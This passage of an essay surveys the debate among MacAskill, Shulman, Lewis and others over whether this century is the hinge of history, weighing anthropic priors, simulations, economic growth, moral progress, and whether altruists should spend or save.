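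The cancellation view is a stronger position than saying that earliness is powerful evidence. If you start at 1 in 10^90 and need earliness to raise the probability by 88 orders of magnitude, you may distrust such a huge update and make only part of it. On the cancellation view, there is no huge update to distrust, because you never had reason to think you might be a random member of the whole population. The two approaches give the same probability if you update in full, and both require you to judge how likely early people are to be influential.

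But cancellation between worlds of different sizes depends on a disputed rule. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, finding yourself early is half as likely in a world with twice as many people, so being early is evidence for the smaller world. This is the doomsday argument, which infers from our early position that humanity probably won't last long. The effects cancel again if you add the rule that favours worlds with more people, or if you compare yourself only with people who know they live in the 21st century. Lukas's example avoids the dispute because its cancellation holds for any fixed number of people.

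### Simulated hinges

The comment about bacteria made an exception for simulations, because simulated copies of us would make experiences like ours more common. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill had argued separately that our descendants would probably want to simulate the most influential period in history, just as historians study the industrial revolution more than 4th-century Indonesia. So if we seem to be at the hinge, we are more likely to be in a simulation. The case for preventing extinction would then be weaker, since a simulation probably has a short future and its makers could run another. MacAskill didn't put much weight on this argument, and thought it more likely that the arguments for the hinge were not very strong.

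Shulman replied with an example in which people at the real hinge influence 10^60 future people, and simulators make 10^50 copies of them, each able to affect only their own life. People at some less important time influence 10^55 future people and have 10^42 copies. The copies of people at the hinge number one ten-billionth of the future people the originals influence. If the originals and their copies reason alike, nearly all the good from reasoning well comes through the originals.

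MacAskill answered that simulations could still change which hypothesis deserves more weight. With Shulman's numbers, someone who seems to be at the hinge has about a 1 in 10^50 chance of being an original, so their expected influence is 10^60/10^50, or 10^10 people. Someone who seems to be at the less important time has about a 1 in 10^42 chance, so their expected influence is 10^55/10^42, or 10^13 people. By this calculation, you should care a thousand times more about the possibility that you live at the less important time.

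A commenter objected that this combines the self-sampling assumption with causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of your own act. Someone choosing in advance for every original and copy would still do what is best for the hinge, because the original there influences 10^60 people no matter how many copies exist. So Shulman's reply works if you choose a policy for everyone in your situation, but not under causal decision theory. He also accepted that the conclusion might change if there were so many simulations that they contained most of the value in history.

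## How far MacAskill updates, and why he stops there

MacAskill starts from a tiny prior and updates to an estimate of 0.1% to 1%, which he called "very made-up and very unstable" in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. In a November 2020 comment, Gregory Lewis asked whether his real estimate was nearer 0.1% or one in a million. MacAskill said 0.1%, because being early, living on a single planet and growing so fast should together produce "an enormous update".

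MacAskill's update is enormous. Moving from the published prior of 1 in 100 million to 0.1% multiplies the probability by about 100,000, and starting from 1 in 10^18 multiplies it by 10^15. His final estimate is still 10 to 100 times lower than the 10% he counts as significant.

### A single planet and fast growth

In the published version, MacAskill grants two arguments that we live at the hinge of history. One is that everybody lives on one planet, so a single disaster could end civilisation, and anyone can communicate with almost anyone else instantly. Total resources are also small, so any given sum is a larger share of them than it would be in an interstellar civilisation. MacAskill puts particular weight on this last point, which is Shulman's population factor in another form.

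MacAskill thinks the danger of having only one planet is easy to exaggerate. The natural risk of an asteroid collision is about 1 in 100 million a year, and astronomers have already found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 km across. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six, but almost two-thirds of that comes from misaligned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people, with goals that conflict with theirs), and a second planet would offer little protection against it. Humanity may also stay on one planet for thousands or tens of thousands of years, so being on one planet now isn't a reason to think this century is more influential than the next few.

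The other argument, which MacAskill considers the strongest, comes from the economist Robin Hanson. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year, which can't continue indefinitely. Even at 2% growth, in 10,000 years there would be 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. If the future depends on how people handle a few critical technologies, the most influential time is more likely to come while technology is advancing quickly, because people are more likely to discover those technologies then. MacAskill says that if you think there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, you should think there is at least a 10% chance that we are in the most influential 10,000 years.

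Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that 10% comes to 0.1% per century, the bottom of MacAskill's range. If fast growth lasts only 1,000 years, it comes to 1% per century, the top of his range, though he doesn't derive his estimate this way. He accepts that the peak of influence could easily fall in the coming few millennia, but denies that either argument singles out today. He adds that rapid change may even reduce longtermists' influence, because long-term projects are easier to plan in a stable world.

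The weak step is the even spread across centuries. One commenter on the 2019 post argued that calendar time is a poor measure when growth accelerates. Human output has grown by seven or eight powers of ten over history, and the growth rate has risen by three or four. If the rate rises tenfold again, a century would allow nine more powers of ten, which is more growth than in all of history so far. The commenter thought the chance of another such rise within about a century was certainly above 10%. If it happened, much of what MacAskill spreads over millennia would fall within the next hundred years or so. Pre-emption also favours the earlier centuries in the period over the later ones.

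### Lewis on the missing numbers

Lewis complained that nobody could tell from the published text how much MacAskill was updating. MacAskill argues there that the informal case for high risk or lock-in should count for less than "decisive" evidence, so it can raise a prior of 1 in 100 million to one in a million at most. To reach 0.1%, the remaining considerations must raise it by a further factor of at least 1,000, yet MacAskill calls them only "compelling" and then "far from watertight". Lewis thought this concealed the size of the update, since a reader who trusted the text would end up a thousand times more sceptical than MacAskill.

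MacAskill was surprised that his view wasn't clear, and pointed to passages where he calls the arguments strong. But he accepted that he should judge his clarity by how readers understood him. He had one day left to edit the paper and made some minor changes, which he doubted would satisfy Lewis. In *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, Ben Snodin also regretted the lack of figures for MacAskill's prior and posterior.

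Part of the gap arises because the 0.1% estimate is for this being the most influential century, while the published prior is for being among the million most influential people. Lewis anticipated this defence and thought it made matters worse, because if the claim about the century can be reasonably probable while the claim about people is astronomically improbable, the claim about people is a confusing way to state the hinge hypothesis.

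Lewis also objected, more damagingly, that the estimate is far too precise for the method. The priors MacAskill mentions span ten orders of magnitude, and nothing in the update narrows that range. Suppose the best guess is 0.3%, but the odds could be wrong by a factor of 100,000 in either direction, with every order of magnitude equally likely. About a quarter of the range then lies above even odds, and the average probability over the whole range is about 25%, well above the level MacAskill argues against.

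Lewis suggested treating the low base rate as one reason to lower an overall judgement, rather than as the required starting point. MacAskill agreed, and said he had not meant to sound confident in a particular figure. This is a large concession, because someone who starts with an overall judgement of 20% and lowers it because the claim looks suspicious does not need evidence that favours the claim by a factor of ten million.

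### Should someone in 1600 have saved?

MacAskill's other reason for stopping there is an inductive argument that doesn't depend on the prior. He argues that people's influence has grown over time, mainly because they know more, and that knowledge will keep growing, so we should expect the people who inherit our resources to use them better than we could.

MacAskill's main example is a well-educated European in 1600, who he thinks should have passed resources on to us. This person believed in werewolves and in witches who could summon storms, had no idea how long humanity might last, and accepted slavery and the torture of heretics. He considers the moral errors the most important, because they would have led even a generous person to the wrong priorities. He expects our descendants to find that we made comparable errors. For instance, we have no good theory of how to weigh tiny probabilities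 of enormous value, and little idea how well civilisation would recover from a collapse. He doesn't think altruists should save forever, because learning will eventually slow down and each delay leaves less of the future to improve.

The argument from moral progress works only if later values will be better, not just different. Snodin was sympathetic to the view that moral values only go in and out of fashion, and that recent societies seem wiser because they think more like us. MacAskill acknowledged in 2019 that much depends on this issue. If values are only a matter of what each person happens to care about, the Victorians had good reason to act on theirs instead of leaving their money to us.

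In 2020 MacAskill used a similar comparison against the view that being early is enough to show that we are at the hinge. If it were, hunter-gatherers and medieval farmers should have been able to do even more direct good than we can. He asked readers to imagine either giving a bag of oats to an altruist in one of those periods or selling it today and using the money. He thought the oats would do more good today, unless speeding up economic growth is far more valuable than most effective altruists believe.

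A commenter replied that a 50 kg bag sells for about £6 now but would have been a much larger share of a medieval person's wealth. That person might also have been the first to publish a case for animal welfare, or might have helped to establish science. The example still counts against any view on which influence only declines from the first human onwards, but not against Shulman's, which requires both a real chance of lock-in and someone trying to steer it. A medieval farmer had neither, so Shulman can agree that influence has risen since then and still expect it to fall later.

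### What people could have known in 1960

In 2019, MacAskill extended the inductive argument almost to the present, claiming that an altruist a few decades ago wouldn't have thought of the risks from AI or synthetic biology. Shulman disputed this in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. Alan Turing, John von Neumann and other pioneers of computing had discussed the possibility of advanced AI and global disaster, and in the early 20th century forward-looking people already feared engineered plagues. Shulman thought anyone compiling a list of extinction risks would have found both, and could have started on the theory of AI alignment or pressed for better control of biological weapons.

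MacAskill conceded that his claim was "at least too strong, and probably just wrong", though he wasn't sure he would have picked out AI in the 1950s. He cited the Foresight Institute, which concentrated on nanotechnology in the late 1980s, as an example of how idealistic futurists could choose the wrong problem. In the published version, he accepts that people could have known about the risks from new technology in 1920 or 1970, and calls the argument less clear-cut for those periods. He still maintains that little could be done about AI or synthetic biology at the time, which is one of the points Shulman had denied.

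Shulman's other reply is that growing knowledge mostly increases what an era can do in total, while MacAskill defines "influential" by the effect of one extra unit of resources. That extra unit may achieve less as knowledge grows, because other people have already taken the best opportunities. Eradicating smallpox did far more good for its cost than the health projects donors choose among today, and founding a field such as AI safety or population ethics does much more per person than enlarging it by 1%. In a world where everyone had the right values and knew how to act on them, another longtermist would make almost no difference.

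Shulman found it quite plausible that 1960 was a much better time than now for direct work on existential risk, even without hindsight. He expected each longtermist's influence to fall further as the movement grew. If he is right about 1960, the hinge hypothesis is strictly false, because the most influential time has already passed. That would still favour spending, since MacAskill had written that a steady fall in influence would be a good reason to act now. A commenter, probably Shulman, asked MacAskill how likely it was that this century would be more influential than any later one, and thought the probability should be substantially higher than that of its being the most influential in all of history.

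MacAskill conceded part of this too. He said that concern for the long-run future being very low now, but not absent, is a "pretty good" argument that we live at the hinge of history, and admitted that he hadn't listed it. He found it easier to believe that we have extraordinary influence because we care about something others neglect than because we have greater insight.

MacAskill did not change his view of what a longtermist in 1600 should have done. Shulman agreed with him that such a person should mostly have invested, first by building a movement and later in financial assets, but thought some direct work would also have been worthwhile, such as helping scientific institutions grow. MacAskill answered that nobody in 1600 could have known that this was a good way to influence the distant future. A commenter, evidently Shulman, replied that few people hold longtermist ideas today, just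 as few held Francis Bacon's ideas about science in 1600, so today's longtermists should be compared with an unusually well-informed person of that time.

The two arguments are compatible. Influence could have been low in 1600, high in 1960 and somewhat lower now, in which case whether the trend favours saving depends on the starting year. MacAskill's argument is convincing over four centuries, but the last 60 years are a better guide to the next 60, and he and Shulman disagree about whether influence rose or fell over that period.

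### Spending or saving

A more influential century in the future wouldn't justify saving everything for it because, as Shulman pointed out, spending has diminishing returns within any one period. If each doubling of spending does the same amount of extra good, a period ten times as influential as another should get ten times as much money. A donor dividing a fund between two such periods would still spend about 9% of it in the less influential one.

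Shulman also thought that effective altruists were already saving most of what they had. Small donors hold most of their wealth as future earnings, and Good Ventures, a large foundation, was investing the vast majority of its assets. Including the resources of people who had not yet joined the movement, he guessed that it was spending 1–2% of the total a year, or less. Much of that spending went on building new fields, which is partly an investment. MacAskill agreed about the facts but attributed them to a shortage of managers and the difficulty of borrowing to give, not to any plan. He too favoured a mixture of spending and saving. The two therefore disagreed less about what to do than their probabilities suggest.

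Saving also works only if the money stays with people who will use it well. MacAskill thought a careful small donor could keep the yearly risk of losing a fund to theft or bad changes in its purpose below 2%. A commenter doubted this, guessing that charities typically keep to their founding values for about a decade after the founders leave. At a 5% return and a 1% yearly risk of loss, a fund's expected value grows 48-fold in a century. At a 10% risk, it shrinks to about 0.35% of the original donation. This difference in risk matters more than either MacAskill's or Shulman's estimate of how likely we are to be living at the hinge.

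The low prior may also count against saving, an objection that a commenter, probably Shulman, raised in 2019 before Shlegeris did. MacAskill supported his reply to Shlegeris with the example of a donor who has 70 years left to live. If the value of the best opportunities varies a lot from year to year, and the donor is too small to run into diminishing returns, the donor should spend the whole fund in the single best year and save in the other 69. Spending now therefore requires the belief that this is one of the best years, while saving requires only the belief that a better one is coming.

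This reply is good but incomplete, because the donor still has to recognise the right year, as a commenter noticed. If the best opportunity so far appears in year 19, a donor who distrusts every argument that now is the time to spend will distrust the argument for spending then too, and will keep saving until death. MacAskill said he could imagine evidence that would make him confident of being at the hinge. His position depends on this, because if no evidence could persuade him, his scepticism would be a reason never to spend.

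### The next thousand years

The astronomical prior also doesn't apply to the 70-year example, because the donor is comparing this year with 69 others rather than with a trillion years of galactic history. In the published version, MacAskill accepts that the relevant comparison is with times we can pass resources on to, a point he credits to Lewis. He therefore considers a restricted claim, that we are among the most influential people living over the next thousand years. He grants that this is much more plausible than the original claim but thinks a similar argument defeats it. In his view, it is still unlikely in advance that the best time is now, and the arguments from growth and from our living on a single planet apply about equally to the next few centuries.

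The argument is similar in form but much weaker. Snodin imagined that there will be one 20-year period in the next thousand years when altruists should spend instead of save. The prior for being in that period now is 1 in 50, which has to rise only about fivefold to reach 10%. If every century is equally likely, the prior for this one is 1 in 10, which is already MacAskill's threshold for significant credence. Snodin thought this prior justified some scepticism and also justified spending at least some money now.

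MacAskill still discusses the original claim, that we live at the most influential time ever, because some people believe it. On the Bostrom–Yudkowsky account of AI, the arrival of superintelligence determines everything that follows, so people alive then live at the most influential time ever, not just the most influential in a thousand years. But for a donor deciding what to do, the remaining question is whether lock-in is likely to come this century or later.

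MacAskill has since changed his mind about the timing. In January 2020, Wiblin and Harris noted in the introduction to his podcast interview that AI now stood out a bit less to him as a pivotal technology. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation he co-founded, he said he had "really changed my view on AI timelines". He now took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, and even more seriously the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI capabilities rise very fast and rapid technological change soon follows. The episode summary describes him as formerly sceptical about the hinge of history and now convinced that humanity is entering one of its most critical periods ever.

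Neither statement replaces the 0.1% to 1% with a new figure, and a period can be critical without being the one in which an extra unit of resources does the most good. But the forecast weakens his reason for stopping there. He had thought the evidence pointed to the next few thousand years rather than to today in particular, and human-level AI within five years would point to today.
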